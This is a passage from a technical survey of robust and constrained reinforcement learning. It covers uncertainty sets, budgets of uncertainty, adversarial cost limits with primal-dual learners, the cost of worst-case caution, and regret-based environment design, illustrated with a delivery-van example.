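Later theory makes it unlikely that the links between states explain these results. Grand-Clément and colleagues show that if rewards don't depend on the next state, a factor-based set is equivalent to a rectangular one. Given the values $v(s')$ of the next states, the most harmful choice of factor $i$ is the one that minimises

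$$\sum_{s'}w_i(s')\,v(s').$$

Neither the current state nor the action appears in this sum, so the same factors are worst at every state and action, and the adversary would gain nothing by varying them. Replacing the factor-based set with the smallest sa-rectangular set that contains it would therefore not change the worst case of any policy that depends only on the current state. Both of Goyal and Grand-Clement's tests used rewards of this kind. A rectangular set allowing the same dynamics at each state and action would have produced an equally good policy, so the advantage of their factor-based set must come from which dynamics it allows at each one.

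The result also means that an r-rectangular set cannot describe the customer with two addresses. In that example, success at one address implies failure at the other, which raises the guarantee from 0 to 1/2. Factors that the adversary chooses separately cannot produce this trade-off.

If rewards do depend on the next state, shared factors can matter, but planning becomes hard again. Grand-Clément proves that finding a policy's worst case is then NP-hard even with a single factor. Memory can also help, as in an example with two states where one unknown probability governs every move and the reward depends on whether the system bets correctly on the next state. With a discount factor of 0.9, the best policy without memory guarantees −3.33, while a policy that uses an early move to guess which state is more common guarantees −2.66.

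### Limiting how much can go wrong at once

A designer may know that the unknowns are separate but doubt that they will all take their worst values together. Bertsimas and Sim (2004), in *The Price of Robustness*, proposed a *budget of uncertainty* for this situation. Their method applies to a limit such as a maximum total weight. Let $x_j$ be the amount of item $j$, $a_j$ its estimated weight per unit and $d_j$ the largest possible error in that estimate. If $b$ is the limit and at most $\Gamma$ of the $n$ estimates can be wrong, the plan must satisfy

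$$\sum_{j=1}^{n}a_jx_j+\max_{|J|\le\Gamma}\ \sum_{j\in J}d_j|x_j|\le b.$$

The second term adds the $\Gamma$ most harmful errors. Setting $\Gamma=0$ trusts every estimate, and setting $\Gamma=n$ gives the full worst case.

The plan has some protection even if more than $\Gamma$ estimates are wrong, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel. If the errors are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, the probability of exceeding the limit is at most

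$$e^{-\Gamma^2/(2n)}.$$

The budget that keeps this below 1% for $n$ items is $\sqrt{2n\ln100}$, which is about 14 for 20 items, 43 for 200 and 136 for 2,000. The designer therefore has to guard against about two thirds of the items in the smallest problem, but only 7% in the largest.

Bertsimas and Sim tried this on a knapsack problem, where the goal is to choose the most valuable set of items within a weight limit. Their problem had 200 items, and each weight could be off by up to 10%.

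| Protection | Value of the selection | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5,592 | |
| Budget of 36.8 | 5,506 | 1.5% |
| Full worst case | 5,283 | 5.5% |

The loss in value is the *price of robustness* in the title. With the budget of 36.8, the selection exceeds the limit with a probability of at most 0.57%, according to a sharper bound in the same paper, compared with 3.4% from the simple formula. Full protection would remove the remaining risk but lose more than three times as much value.

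Mannor, Mebel and Xu (2012) applied a similar idea to dynamics in *Lightning Does Not Strike Twice*. They assume that a system departs from its estimated dynamics only a limited number of times. This links the states, because a departure in one place leaves fewer for the others. A planner that can see each departure can still work step by step if it adds the number of remaining departures to the state. For example, it would find the best action to take at junction 4 with one departure left. Goyal and Grand-Clement mention that Mannor, Mebel and Xu later extended the approach to a broader class, *k-rectangular* sets, which planners can also handle efficiently.

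Suppose the van can drive through town, past ten junctions, or take a motorway that always takes 100 minutes. Each junction normally takes 5 minutes, and a jam adds 10. A rectangular set allows all ten junctions to jam, which would take 150 minutes, so the planner chooses the motorway. If the set allows at most two jams, the worst case through town is 70 minutes, so the planner chooses the town route. If each junction jams independently on 5% of days, more than two jam on only 1.2% of days.

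A budget suits independent faults, as assumed here, but it is dangerous when faults have a common cause. If a storm jams all ten junctions together on 5% of days, each junction still jams as often as before, but the van needs 150 minutes on those days.

### How large should the set be?

The size of the set usually comes from data. If $n$ independent trips give an estimated success rate $\hat p$, a standard bound called Hoeffding's inequality puts the true rate within

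$$\epsilon=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of $\hat p$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. At 95% confidence, 100 trips give a margin of 0.14. In the first section, the shortcut with an estimated success rate of 0.9 remained the better choice as long as the margin was below 0.4, and 12 trips are enough for that.

A plan depends on many such estimates, and the set has to contain all their true values at once. Planners usually ensure this by dividing the allowed error probability $\delta$ among the estimates. With 40 combinations of state and action, each with one unknown success rate, keeping every margin below 0.4 takes 24 trips per combination, and with 1,000 combinations it takes 34. The number of trips per combination grows slowly, but the planner needs data on every combination, because an untried action could have any success rate from 0 to 1.

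Grand-Clément states what such a set guarantees. Let $P_0$ be the true dynamics, $\mathcal U$ the set built from the data, $\pi^*$ the minimax policy and $z^*$ its worst-case value. Then

$$\Pr\big[V(\pi^*;P_0)\ge z^*\big]\ \ge\ \Pr\big[P_0\in\mathcal U\big].$$

If the set contains the true dynamics, a policy's true value cannot be lower than its worst value over the set. This holds for every policy at once, so comparing thousands of policies before picking one does not weaken the guarantee. An ordinary estimate of the chosen policy's value would tend to be too high, because picking the highest estimate favors policies whose values were overestimated (the optimizer's curse).

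The policy may well achieve $z^*$ even if the true dynamics lie outside the set, so a set with 95% coverage can be much more cautious than 95% confidence in the result requires. Suppose a route has 100 roads, and the estimated time for each may be off by up to a minute. A rectangular set adds 100 minutes to the worst case. If the errors are independent and symmetric, however, the total error exceeds 31 minutes with a probability below 1%, by Bertsimas and Sim's bound. A set that limits the total error to 31 minutes would be enough for this route, even though it leaves out many combinations of errors that are consistent with the data.

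The guarantee covers only the average result over many runs, so a single day can turn out worse than $z^*$. It doesn't imply that $z^*$ is high or that the policy is close to the best one for the true dynamics. The 95% means that if the firm repeatedly collected new records and built a set from them, at least 95% of those sets would contain the true dynamics.

Most importantly, the calculation assumes that the records and the future follow the same fixed dynamics. Suppose the operator of a drawbridge has let the van cross on 90% of 10,000 days. The formula gives a margin of 0.014, so the planner prepares for a crossing rate no lower than 88.6%. If the operator can close the bridge at will, the rate tomorrow could be zero, however many records there are. When someone else controls a component, the designer has to base the set on what that person can do.

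## What changes when the cost limits are adversarial?

Treating the costs as adversarial has larger consequences than treating the rewards as adversarial. A learner can keep its regret low against adversarial rewards, but if an adversary sets the costs, no learner can guarantee both matching the best policy and staying within the limits. With random costs, a learner can do both, and it can meet the limits from the first episode if the designer supplies a safe starting policy.

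### Two ways to fail

Researchers call a decision process with cost limits a *constrained Markov decision process*. Suppose the delivery firm's electricity contract allows the van an average of 80 units a day. The firm can then fail in two ways. It can earn less than the best policy that would have met the limit on average over the whole run, and this shortfall is its regret. It can also use too much electricity. If $c_t(\pi)$ is the expected cost of policy $\pi$ on day $t$ and $\alpha$ is the limit, the *violation* over $T$ days is

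$$V_T=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(c_t(\pi_t)-\alpha\big).$$

With several limits, $V_T$ is the largest of these sums. A learner succeeds if both $R_T$ and $V_T$ grow more slowly than $T$.

In this sum, days under the limit make up for days over it. If a van's limit is 80 units a day, using 90 one day and 70 the next gives no violation. Offsetting like this suits an electricity contract, but Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, point out that avoiding a collision today does not undo yesterday's crash. When violations can't be offset, researchers use the *positive violation*, which counts only the excess on days over the limit and is 10 for the van.

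### Why no learner can manage both

*Online Learning with Sample Path Constraints* (Mannor, Tsitsiklis and Yu, 2009) proved that if the costs are adversarial, no learner can guarantee that regret and violation both grow more slowly than $T$. *No-Regret is not enough! Bandits with General Constraints through Adaptive Regret Minimization* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and Celli, 2024) shows why with a short example. In the van version, the example has two routes, 1,000 days and two possible futures after day 500.

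| Route | Days 1–500 | Days 501–1,000, future A | Days 501–1,000, future B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Express | earns 1, uses 90 | earns 0, uses 70 | earns 1, uses 90 |
| Economy | earns 0, uses 75 | earns 0, uses 75 | earns 0, uses just under 80 |

In future A, a van that always takes the express route uses 80 units a day on average and earns 500. To match that, the learner has to take the express route on nearly all of the first 500 days. If future B follows, the van is almost 5,000 units over the limit and can't make up the excess, because the economy route no longer saves a noticeable amount.

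A learner that wants to meet the limit in future B can take the express route on only $N$ of the first 500 days, where

$$10N\le 5\,(500-N),\qquad\text{so}\qquad N\le 167.$$

In future A it then earns 167 instead of 500. The two futures look the same until day 500, so the learner will lose heavily in one of them. Doubling the length of the contract would double that loss.

The adversary in this example fixes everything in advance and never reacts to the van. The rewards don't have to change either. If the express route earned 1 every day, the cautious learner would earn 667 in future A, while the best policy would earn 1,000.

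Mannor and colleagues give another example, in which the adversary does react to the learner. One action always earns 1, but in each round the adversary decides whether it ends up 1 over the limit or 1 under. A second action is always 1 under the limit and earns less. The adversary keeps the first action over the limit until the learner has used the second in at least a quarter of all rounds so far, then keeps it under the limit for the same number of rounds. At the end of this cycle, always taking the first action would have earned 1 a round and met the limit exactly on average, but the learner has averaged at most 7/8, and the adversary can repeat the cycle forever.

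They also worked out that, with a single limit, the most a learner can guarantee in their game is an average reward of $1-q$, where $q$ is the share of rounds in which the first action was over the limit. At $q=1/2$, the learner can guarantee only half the reward of the best policy in hindsight.

### The four combinations

The table gives the best known rates for each way of modelling the rewards and costs, omitting constants and logarithms. $H$ is the number of steps in an episode, and one step can put the system at most 1 over or under its limit. $\rho$ is the Slater margin when costs are random, and the largest margin that a single policy keeps in every episode when costs are adversarial.

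| Rewards | Costs | Reward | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| random | random | within $\sqrt T$ of the best policy | $\sqrt T$ |
| adversarial | random | within $\sqrt T$ of the best policy | $\sqrt T$ |
| random | adversarial | a fraction $\rho/(\rho+H)$ of the best policy's reward | $\sqrt T$ |
| adversarial | adversarial | a fraction $\rho/(\rho+H)$ of the best policy's reward | $\sqrt T$ |

The rate for random rewards is $\sqrt T$ rather than the $\ln T$ that the bandit algorithms achieved, because these results also cover problems in which the best policies are almost equally good.

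The rates change only with how the costs are modeled. If an adversary lowers every reward, the standard for measuring regret falls too, but a cost limit of 80 units stays at 80 whatever the adversary does to the costs.

A learner doesn't need to know which row it is in. Germano, Stradi and colleagues (2024), in *A Best-of-Both-Worlds Algorithm for Constrained MDPs with Long-Term Constraints*, gave the first algorithm for constrained decision processes that adapts in this way, but it has to see every reward and cost in the environment after each episode. Stradi, Lunghi and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-Both-Worlds Policy Optimization for CMDPs with Bandit Feedback*, need only the rewards and costs along the path that the system took. (Here "best of both worlds" refers to random and adversarial costs. In the bandit results it referred to rewards.)

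### Putting a price on the cost

Both algorithms are *primal-dual*. They put a price on each unit over the limit and run two learners at once. The first chooses policies to maximise the reward minus the price of any excess,

$$r_t(\pi)-y_t\,\big(c_t(\pi)-\alpha\big),$$

where $y_t$ is the current price. The second raises the price after an episode over the limit and lowers it after one under the limit:

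$$y_{t+1}=\max\{0,\;y_t+\eta\,(c_t-\alpha)\}.$$

Suppose a fast route earns 9 and goes 2 over the limit, while a slow one earns 5 and stays 3 under. At a price of zero, the first learner takes the fast route, so the price rises. At a price of 0.8, both routes are worth 7.4, since $9-1.6=5+2.4$. If costs are stable, the price settles around 0.8 and the van takes the fast route on about 60% of days. That mixture meets the limit exactly, and no policy within the limit earns more.

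The price must not grow too large, because it scales the numbers the first learner works with, and that learner's regret grows in proportion. A designer who knows $\rho$ can cap the price at the order of $H/\rho$. But when costs are adversarial, $\rho$ depends on costs that haven't happened yet, so the designer can't learn it from early trials.

Without a suitable cap, two learners with low regret can still break the limit badly. Bernasconi and colleagues construct a 900-day example with three routes. The safe route gives no reward and always stays $\rho$ under the limit. Route A gives a reward of 1 a day for the first 300 days, and route B does the same for the next 300. Both routes exactly meet the limit throughout those 600 days. In the last 300 days, both give no reward and exceed the limit by $\rho$ each day. The penalty per unit over the limit is zero for the first 600 days and $1/\rho$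 after that, so each day over the limit incurs a penalty of 1.

A learner that takes A, switches to B and then stays on B gains 600 and loses 300, for a net score of 300. The safe route would also have scored 300 after the penalty, so the learner has no regret. It has still broken the limit for 300 days in a row, which the regret total doesn't show because the early gains offset the later losses.

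Over the last 300 days, the same learner has a regret of 600. Using learners whose regret is low in every stretch of episodes fixes this and keeps the Lagrange multipliers bounded without a cap based on $\rho$. Stradi and colleagues prove that with $m$ limits, the multipliers sum to at most $112mH^2/\rho^2$.

That bound is large, at 2,800 for $\rho=2$, $H=10$ and one limit, and it multiplies $\sqrt T$ in the guarantees. The proof also requires $T$ to be at least the fourth power of the bound, or about 60 trillion episodes. In shorter runs with random costs, the algorithm still keeps regret and violation to order $T^{3/4}$, but the guaranteed fraction under adversarial costs applies only to runs at least that long.

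### One sixth of the best reward

The fraction $\rho/(\rho+H)$ comes from mixing two policies. The safest policy stays at least $\rho$ under the limit in every episode. The best policy in hindsight meets the limit on average, but in a single episode it might go over by as much as $H$. If the system follows the best policy with probability $x$ and the safest one otherwise, it is certain to meet the limit in every episode when

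$$xH\le(1-x)\rho,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad x\le\frac{\rho}{\rho+H}.$$

Rewards are never negative here, so the mixture earns at least a fraction $x$ of the best policy's reward. The learner doesn't know either policy in advance, but it can do about as well as the mixture because the mixture never breaks the limit.

With $\rho=2$ and $H=10$, the guaranteed fraction is $2/12$, or one sixth. The best policy could exceed the limit by 10 on a sixth of occasions, and the safest policy stays 2 below it on the other five sixths, so the excess and the slack cancel. If the best policy would have earned 600,000, the learner is guaranteed about 100,000. Since $\rho$ cannot exceed $H$, the guaranteed fraction is never more than one half.

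In a bandit, $H$ is 1 and the fraction is $\rho/(1+\rho)$. Bernasconi and colleagues use the two-futures example to prove that no learner can guarantee a larger fraction. If 10 units of electricity count as 1, the economy route's margin is 0.5 and the fraction is one third, which matches the cautious learner's 167 out of 500. *Beyond Primal-Dual Methods in Bandits with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints* (2024) reaches the same fraction for bandits without using the primal-dual method.

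Another way around the impossibility is to change the comparison policy. If that policy must meet the limit in every episode, rather than only on average, a learner can again keep both regret and violation to order $\sqrt T$. In the van example, this rules out taking the express route every day. The best remaining policy takes it with probability 1/3 and earns 167 in future A, so the cautious learner now has no regret, although it earns the same amount as before. This lower standard is right if the firm must meet the limit each day, because the firm could never have used the excluded policy. If only the average matters, the firm still loses 333.

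*Rate-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Linear CMDPs* (Yu, Wei and Lee, 2026) uses this standard for problems with very many states, where known features of each state and action determine the rewards, costs and dynamics. The algorithm needs no safety margin, and its guarantee also holds for positive violation. The best earlier algorithm for such problems had a rate of $K^{3/4}$ over $K$ episodes. For a million episodes, that is about 32,000, compared with 1,000 for $\sqrt K$. However, the learner must see the complete reward and cost functions after each episode.

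### Meeting random limits in every episode

If the costs are random, a learner facing adversarial rewards can aim for much less violation than $\sqrt T$. The achievable results depend on what the designer knows about safe policies. The table combines results from Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues with later ones by Zuo and Stradi. In the table, $d$ is the margin of a policy that the designer already knows to be safe, and $\rho$ is the Slater margin, which may be much larger than $d$.

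| What the designer knows | Positive violation | Regret, for margins below 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Some policy meets the limits | $\sqrt T$ | $\sqrt T$ |
| Some unknown policy has a margin | $1/\rho^4$ | $\sqrt T/\rho^2+1/\rho^4$ |
| A policy with margin $d$ | 0 | $\sqrt T/\rho+1/(d\rho)$ |

In the first case, the learner considers every policy whose cost could still be within the limit given the data so far. With high probability, this set always contains the best safe policy, so regret stays low. It also contains some unsafe policies, which the learner discards as its estimates improve.

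A learner that must never break a limit can't start this way, because at first it knows nothing about the costs and any untested policy may be unsafe. It needs a known safe policy to mix with the one it wants to try. Let $\alpha$ be the limit, $\beta$ the cost of the safe policy, and $w$ a cautious estimate of the new policy's cost, set high enough that the true cost almost certainly lies below it. If $w$ is above the limit, the learner follows the safe policy with probability

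$$\lambda=\frac{w-\alpha}{w-\beta}.$$

$\lambda$ is the smallest probability for which the expected cost $\lambda\beta+(1-\lambda)w$ is at most $\alpha$. With a limit of 10, a safe cost of 6 and an estimate of 12, $\lambda$ is $2/6$, or one third, and the expected cost is $\tfrac13\cdot6+\tfrac23\cdot12=10$. If there are several limits, the learner computes $\lambda$ for each and uses the largest.

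The learner draws one of the two policies at the start of each episode and follows it to the end. The limit therefore holds for the expected cost before the draw, and the cost may average 12 in two out of three episodes. The literature calls these limits *hard constraints*, but a designer who cannot accept any such episode needs a stricter rule.

### Why a small margin is expensive

In the first episode, the learner has to assume the highest possible cost. If an episode has 20 steps and each costs at most 1, this estimate is $w=20$. The estimate falls as the learner gathers data. The next table shows how often the learner has to follow the safe policy when the limit is 10.

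| Estimated cost $w$ | Safe cost 6 (margin 4) | Safe cost 9 (margin 1) | Safe cost 9.9 (margin 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 71% | 91% | 99% |
| 12 | 33% | 67% | 95% |
| 11 | 20% | 50% | 91% |
| 10.1 | 2% | 9% | 50% |

With a margin of 0.1, the learner runs the new policy in only one of the first hundred or so episodes. In the rest, it earns whatever the safe policy earns, which may be very little, and it collects hardly any data that could bring $w$ down. Even when the estimate is only 1% above the limit, the learner has to use the safe policy half the time.

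Some of this regret is unavoidable. After $T$ episodes, a learner can estimate an average cost only to within about $1/\sqrt T$, so it can't tell a policy at the limit from one that is $1/\sqrt T$ above it. To be safe, it has to mix in a safer policy with probability about $1/(\rho\sqrt T)$, even if this turns out to be unnecessary. Over $T$ episodes, this adds up to a regret of order $\sqrt T/\rho$. With $\rho=0.1$ and a million episodes, the learner uses the safer policy in about 10,000 of them.

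The formula contains $\rho$ and not $d$ because the learner can first look for a safer policy than the one it was given. Zuo and Stradi's algorithm does this before it takes rewards into account. It keeps an optimistic estimate of the largest attainable margin and a cautious estimate of the margin of the policy it is testing, and uses the mixing rule to stay safe during the search. The search stops when the cautious estimate is at least half the optimistic one. The policy it has found then has a margin of at least $\rho/2$, and the algorithm uses it in place of the original safe policy for the rest of the run.

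Suppose $d=0.01$ and $\rho=0.1$. Ignoring constants and the size of the problem, the search needs about $1/\rho^2=100$ episodes of testing, but the small initial margin allows only about one test every ten episodes, so the search takes about $1/(d\rho)=1{,}000$ episodes. Over a million episodes, the total regret is of order 11,000, compared with 100,000 for a learner that keeps using the original policy. Zuo and Stradi prove that no algorithm that meets the limits in every episode can improve on this by more than logarithmic factors.

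If the designer knows only that some policy satisfies the limits with a margin, the learner must find such a policy by trial and error, and will break the limits while it searches. Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues show that the total violation stays below a constant, however long the system runs. The constant is of order $1/\rho^4$, or 10,000 at $\rho=0.1$. By this measure, the simpler method, with violation of order $\sqrt T$, is better until $T$ reaches about 100 million.

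### Costs that are mostly random

Real costs may fall between random and adversarial. With earlier best-of-both-worlds algorithms, a learner's guarantee drops from nearly all of the best reward to a sixth of it once the costs are even slightly adversarial. A few bad days shouldn't weaken the guarantee that much. *Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs* (Stradi, Kalupahana and colleagues, 2026) closes part of the gap between these two guarantees for bandits. It measures corruption, $C$, as the total distance between the average costs in each round and the fixed costs that fit them best. Changes in the rewards don't count towards $C$, so the rewards may be fully adversarial.

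If the learner sees the costs of all actions after each round, regret and positive violation are both of order $\sqrt T+C$, even if the learner doesn't know the corruption $C$. With a million rounds and a corruption of 1,000, each is about 2,000. In the example with two futures, the express route's cost moves from one extreme to the other halfway through. Future A therefore has a corruption of at least 1,000 over 1,000 days, so the guarantee is empty, as the impossibility result implies.

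A learner that sees only the cost of the action it took is much more vulnerable. It first spends about $T^\beta$ rounds in total trying every action, where the designer chooses the exponent $\beta$ (not the safe cost above). Regret is then of order $T^\beta+C\,T^{1-\beta}$, and positive violation is of order $T^{\max\{1/2,\beta\}}+C$.

| Corruption, over a million rounds | Regret with $\beta=1/2$ | Regret with $\beta=3/4$ |
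|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 32,000 |
| 100 | 101,000 | 35,000 |
| 1,000 | no useful guarantee | 63,000 |

The usual choice, $\beta=1/2$, is best if the costs are random, but corrupting one round in a thousand is enough to make its guarantee useless. A longer trial phase protects against this, but it raises the regret when there is no corruption and raises the positive violation from 1,000 to about 32,000.

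### Doing without a safety margin

Many of these guarantees get worse as the margin shrinks, and some problems have no margin because the best a policy can do is meet the limit exactly. The method of Stradi, Lunghi and colleagues has regret on random costs of order $\sqrt T/\rho^2$ or $T^{3/4}$, whichever is smaller. *Beyond Slater's Condition*, by Stradi and colleagues, reduces this to $\sqrt T$ regardless of the margin, with positive violation also of order $\sqrt T$. For $\rho=0.1$ and a million episodes, the regret rate falls from about 32,000 to 1,000.

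Their algorithm estimates each cost from past observations, without using prices, and chooses only policies that could be within the limits. As long as chance could explain the total violation, it weights every observation equally, which is the right way to estimate a random cost. When the violation exceeds that level, it gives recent observations more weight. After 100 observations, for example, the newest might count for 10% of the estimate instead of 1%. The estimates then track the costs as an adversary changes them, and violation stays low without a margin in this case too.

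When costs are adversarial, the reward the learner can guarantee still depends on the margin $\rho$, which is now the safest policy's margin at its worst step. The algorithm earns a fraction $\rho/(1+\rho)$ of what the best policy could earn with no limits, which is a higher standard than before. If the safest policy stays at least 0.2 under the limit at each of 10 steps, the fraction is again one sixth.

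The result for random costs does not contradict the lower bound of $\sqrt T/\rho$, which applies only to learners whose positive violation grows more slowly than $\sqrt T$. A firm that can tolerate exceeding its limit by a total of about 1,000 over a million episodes doesn't need a margin, but one that can tolerate almost no violation has to give up some reward, and more of it when the margin is smaller.

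## What is lost when random parts are treated as worst-case?

Guarding against an adversary lowers reward whenever no adversary appears. In *The Robustness-Performance Tradeoff in Markov Decision Processes*, Xu and Mannor measured this loss for a machine that wears out. At each stage, the owner either replaces the machine at a known price or keeps it running and risks further wear. A worn machine costs more to run, and its running cost is less certain.

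| Policy | Total cost if the estimates are right | Total cost if every running cost is as high as possible |
|---|---|---|
| Trusts the estimates | 16.79 | 29.28 |
| Plans for the worst case | 18.76 | 25.68 |

Full caution raises the cost by 1.97 in normal conditions and lowers it by 3.60 in the worst case. If those are the only two possibilities, full caution lowers the expected cost when the probability of the worst case is above $1.97/(1.97+3.60)$, or about 35%.

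The owner can also compromise. Xu and Mannor give performance under the estimates a weight of $\lambda$ and worst-case performance a weight of $1-\lambda$, and compute the best policy for every $\lambda$ in one procedure. If a running cost has estimate $c$ and could be higher by $\delta$, the weighted cost is

$$\lambda c+(1-\lambda)(c+\delta)=c+(1-\lambda)\delta,$$

so equal weights amount to halving the feared error.

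Compromising between the estimated model and the worst-case model is harder when the dynamics are uncertain. Suppose a van at a junction can take a sure 5, or a gamble worth 8 under the estimated model and 4 under the worst-case model. With equal weights the gamble is worth 6, so the van should take it. But if the van reached the junction by a route that has zero probability under the estimated model, only the worst-case model matters, and the sure 5 is better. The best compromise depends on the van's route, so a planner that looks only at the current state can't find it.

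Some of the loss from caution is avoidable. If two roads both guarantee a reward of 5 but one earns 9 in ordinary traffic, a minimax planner may pick either. Grand-Clément proves that when the uncertainty set contains finitely many models, no policy beats a minimax policy in all of them, but another policy may match it in every model and beat it in some. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Abate, Badings and colleagues, 2025) therefore looks among the policies with the best worst case for one that also does as well as possible when the dynamics are not fully adversarial, which leaves the worst-case guarantee unchanged.

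### A worst-case objective that changes nothing

Caution can also add no protection. In distributionally robust classification, the designer expects future data to differ from the training data. An imagined adversary reweights the training examples, within a limit, and training minimises the weighted loss. *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* (Hu, Niu and colleagues, 2016) proved that if the loss counts mistakes, this objective ranks classifiers in the same order as their ordinary error rates, as long as the adversary can't push the error to 100%.

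The adversary can only move weight from right answers to wrong ones, so the share of wrong answers alone determines the damage. Under the limit used in the experiments, a KL divergence of 0.5, a classifier that is wrong on 10% of examples has a worst-case error of about 50%, and one that is wrong on 20% has a worst-case error of about 66%. The classifier with fewer ordinary mistakes also does better in the worst case.

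In practice, training uses a smooth loss instead of counting mistakes. The adversary's weights then have the same effect as a steeper loss, which makes the classifier more sensitive to outliers.

Hu and colleagues address this by restricting the adversary to changing how common whole groups of examples are. The table gives error rates on three standard datasets, with each class treated as a group.

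| Dataset and test | Ordinary training | Adversary reweights single examples | Adversary reweights classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| letter, same class mix | 14.3% | 15.2% | 19.3% |
| letter, worst class mix | 36.6% | 34.7% | 22.5% |
| adult, same class mix | 15.3% | 15.4% | 18.7% |
| adult, worst class mix | 30.4% | 30.4% | 19.1% |
| satimage, same class mix | 25.2% | 30.8% | 32.2% |
| satimage, worst class mix | 39.5% | 47.9% | 39.6% |

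The unrestricted adversary raised the ordinary error in all 12 of the paper's comparisons. It also raised the error under the worst mix of groups in nine, though some of the differences were small. The restricted adversary lowered the worst-mix error in 11 of the 12, but it usually raised the ordinary error.

These were linear models. *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) shows that a broad class of reweighting methods gives results close to those of ordinary training when models have more parameters than they need to fit the data. A likely reason is that a model that fits every training example has little error left for the example weights to act on. If so, restricting the adversary to groups may not help a large network either.

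### Random variation or an adversary?

Training robots in simulation allows a comparison of random and worst-case treatment in problems with many steps. The designer doesn't know the real robot's exact mass or friction. *Domain randomisation* draws such values at random for each training episode. Adversarial methods look for harmful values instead. RARL trains a second policy that disturbs the robot at every step, while M2TD3 searches for the worst fixed physical parameters.

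*RRLS* (2024) compared these methods with TD3, a standard algorithm with no protection. RARL had a better worst case than TD3 but a lower average in most environments, and in about half of them even its worst case was poorer than that of domain randomisation. M2TD3 improved the worst case and also had a better average than TD3. Worst-case scores from *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems* (2024) show how far apart two adversarial methods can be (higher is better):

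| Environment | Domain randomisation | RARL | M2TD3 | Soft M2TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant 2 | 1.64 | −1.77 | 4.13 | 3.92 |
| HalfCheetah 2 | 2.12 | −0.70 | 2.61 | 2.82 |
| HalfCheetah 3 | 1.09 | −0.81 | 0.93 | 1.53 |
| Hopper 2 | 4.68 | 3.34 | 5.33 | 5.79 |

The soft variant comes from Tanabe, Sato and colleagues' *Max-Min Off-Policy Actor-Critic Method* (2022). It aims less strictly at the worst case to keep a better average, yet its worst case was also better than M2TD3's in three of these four environments, though the differences were small relative to the noise. Tanabe and colleagues treat RARL as pursuing the same objective as M2TD3 by a different search, and they expect it to be unstable because the policy has to learn while its opponent keeps changing. RARL's poor results are therefore partly a failure of training, which makes them weaker evidence about whether the worst case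 was the wrong target.

The adversary's changes must also resemble those that will actually occur. *Time-Constrained Robust MDPs* (2024) tested policies against an adversary that could change the physics only gradually. Domain randomisation beat both RARL and M2TD3 in all five environments, and RARL did worse than TD3 without robust training in two of them. But a version of M2TD3 trained against an equally gradual adversary beat domain randomisation in four of the five environments.

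### Disturbing one component at a time

Newer benchmarks let researchers disturb each component separately. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) provides more than 60 tasks with random or adversarial disturbances for each of the observed state, the observed reward, the action and the environment. *OmniPiano* (2026) does much the same for simulated hands that play the piano.

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared 14 robust algorithms with 6 standard ones under 220 disturbances in *RobustRLlib*. They trained most of the policies in normal conditions, froze them and then applied the disturbances. The robust methods scored higher on average, but their lead fell from 10.3 points under the mildest disturbances to 5.1 under the most severe, on a scale where 100 is a reference score for each task.

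A method's strengths did not reliably match the component it was designed to protect. A method trained with random physics did best when the dynamics changed, as intended, but also when actions took effect late. A method trained against false observations did best under both disturbed observations and disturbed actions. The latter method trained for about 5 million steps, compared with 2 million for the standard version of the same algorithm, so its lead may partly reflect the extra training. When several components changed together, the strongest online and offline methods both fell below half their normal scores.

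### Why the lowest-return adversary picks impossible tasks

An adversary can choose whole environments as well as physical parameters. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) compares three ways to choose mazes for training an agent: at random, by the agent's lowest return, and by its highest regret. These correspond to three classical rules for making decisions without known probabilities. Random choice treats all cases as equally likely, choosing by lowest return follows the minimax rule, and choosing by highest regret follows the minimax regret rule of the statistician Leonard Savage.

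Suppose an agent earns more for reaching the goal quickly and nothing for failing:

| Maze | Best possible return | Agent's return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already mastered | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Short route, not yet learned | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Long route, not yet learned | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Goal walled off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An adversary that minimizes return gets 0 from any of the last three mazes. Once the agent begins to solve the two solvable ones, only the maze with the walled-off goal still gives 0, so the adversary keeps choosing it. Every policy earns the same return in that maze, so training has no better attempts to reinforce. The regret adversary gains nothing from the impossible maze. It chooses the easiest maze that the agent still fails, and moves to harder ones as the agent improves.

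The best possible return is unknown in practice, so Dennis and colleagues train a second agent, the *antagonist*, on the same mazes. They estimate regret as the antagonist's best return over several attempts minus the first agent's average. The adversary and the antagonist learn to increase this difference, and the first agent learns to reduce it.

They then tested the agents on hand-designed mazes. On one called Labyrinth, agents trained by regret succeeded in 40% of trials, those trained by lowest return in 10%, and those trained on random mazes in none. On another, the rates were 18%, 0% and 0%. In a separate experiment, the lowest-return adversary could push on a hopping robot's joints with a force that grew to match the robot's own. Once the adversary had full strength, the robot's reward fell to zero and stayed there.

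Dennis and colleagues prove that if some policy succeeds wherever success is possible, and the reward for success is always clearly higher than for failure, then minimising the largest regret also yields such a policy. Their training method reaches this ideal solution only if all the agents settle into an equilibrium in which the adversary and the antagonist respond to the first agent as well as they jointly can, and nothing ensures that they will.

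The estimate of regret can also be too low. If neither agent can solve a solvable maze, its estimated regret is zero, the same as for an impossible one. Luck can also make the estimate too high. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the outcome is 0 or 1, whatever the agents do. The best of four attempts by the antagonist averages 0.94 and the first agent averages 0.5, so the estimated regret is 0.44 even though there is nothing to learn.

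Even when regret is measured exactly, an adversary that maximizes it can focus on regret that no training can remove. For example, two mazes may look identical but have the goal behind the left door in one and the right door in the other. If the agent may open only one door, its regret will be at least half the reward in at least one of the mazes, whatever policy it follows. The adversary can keep choosing these two mazes and neglect others where the agent's regret is smaller but training could reduce it.

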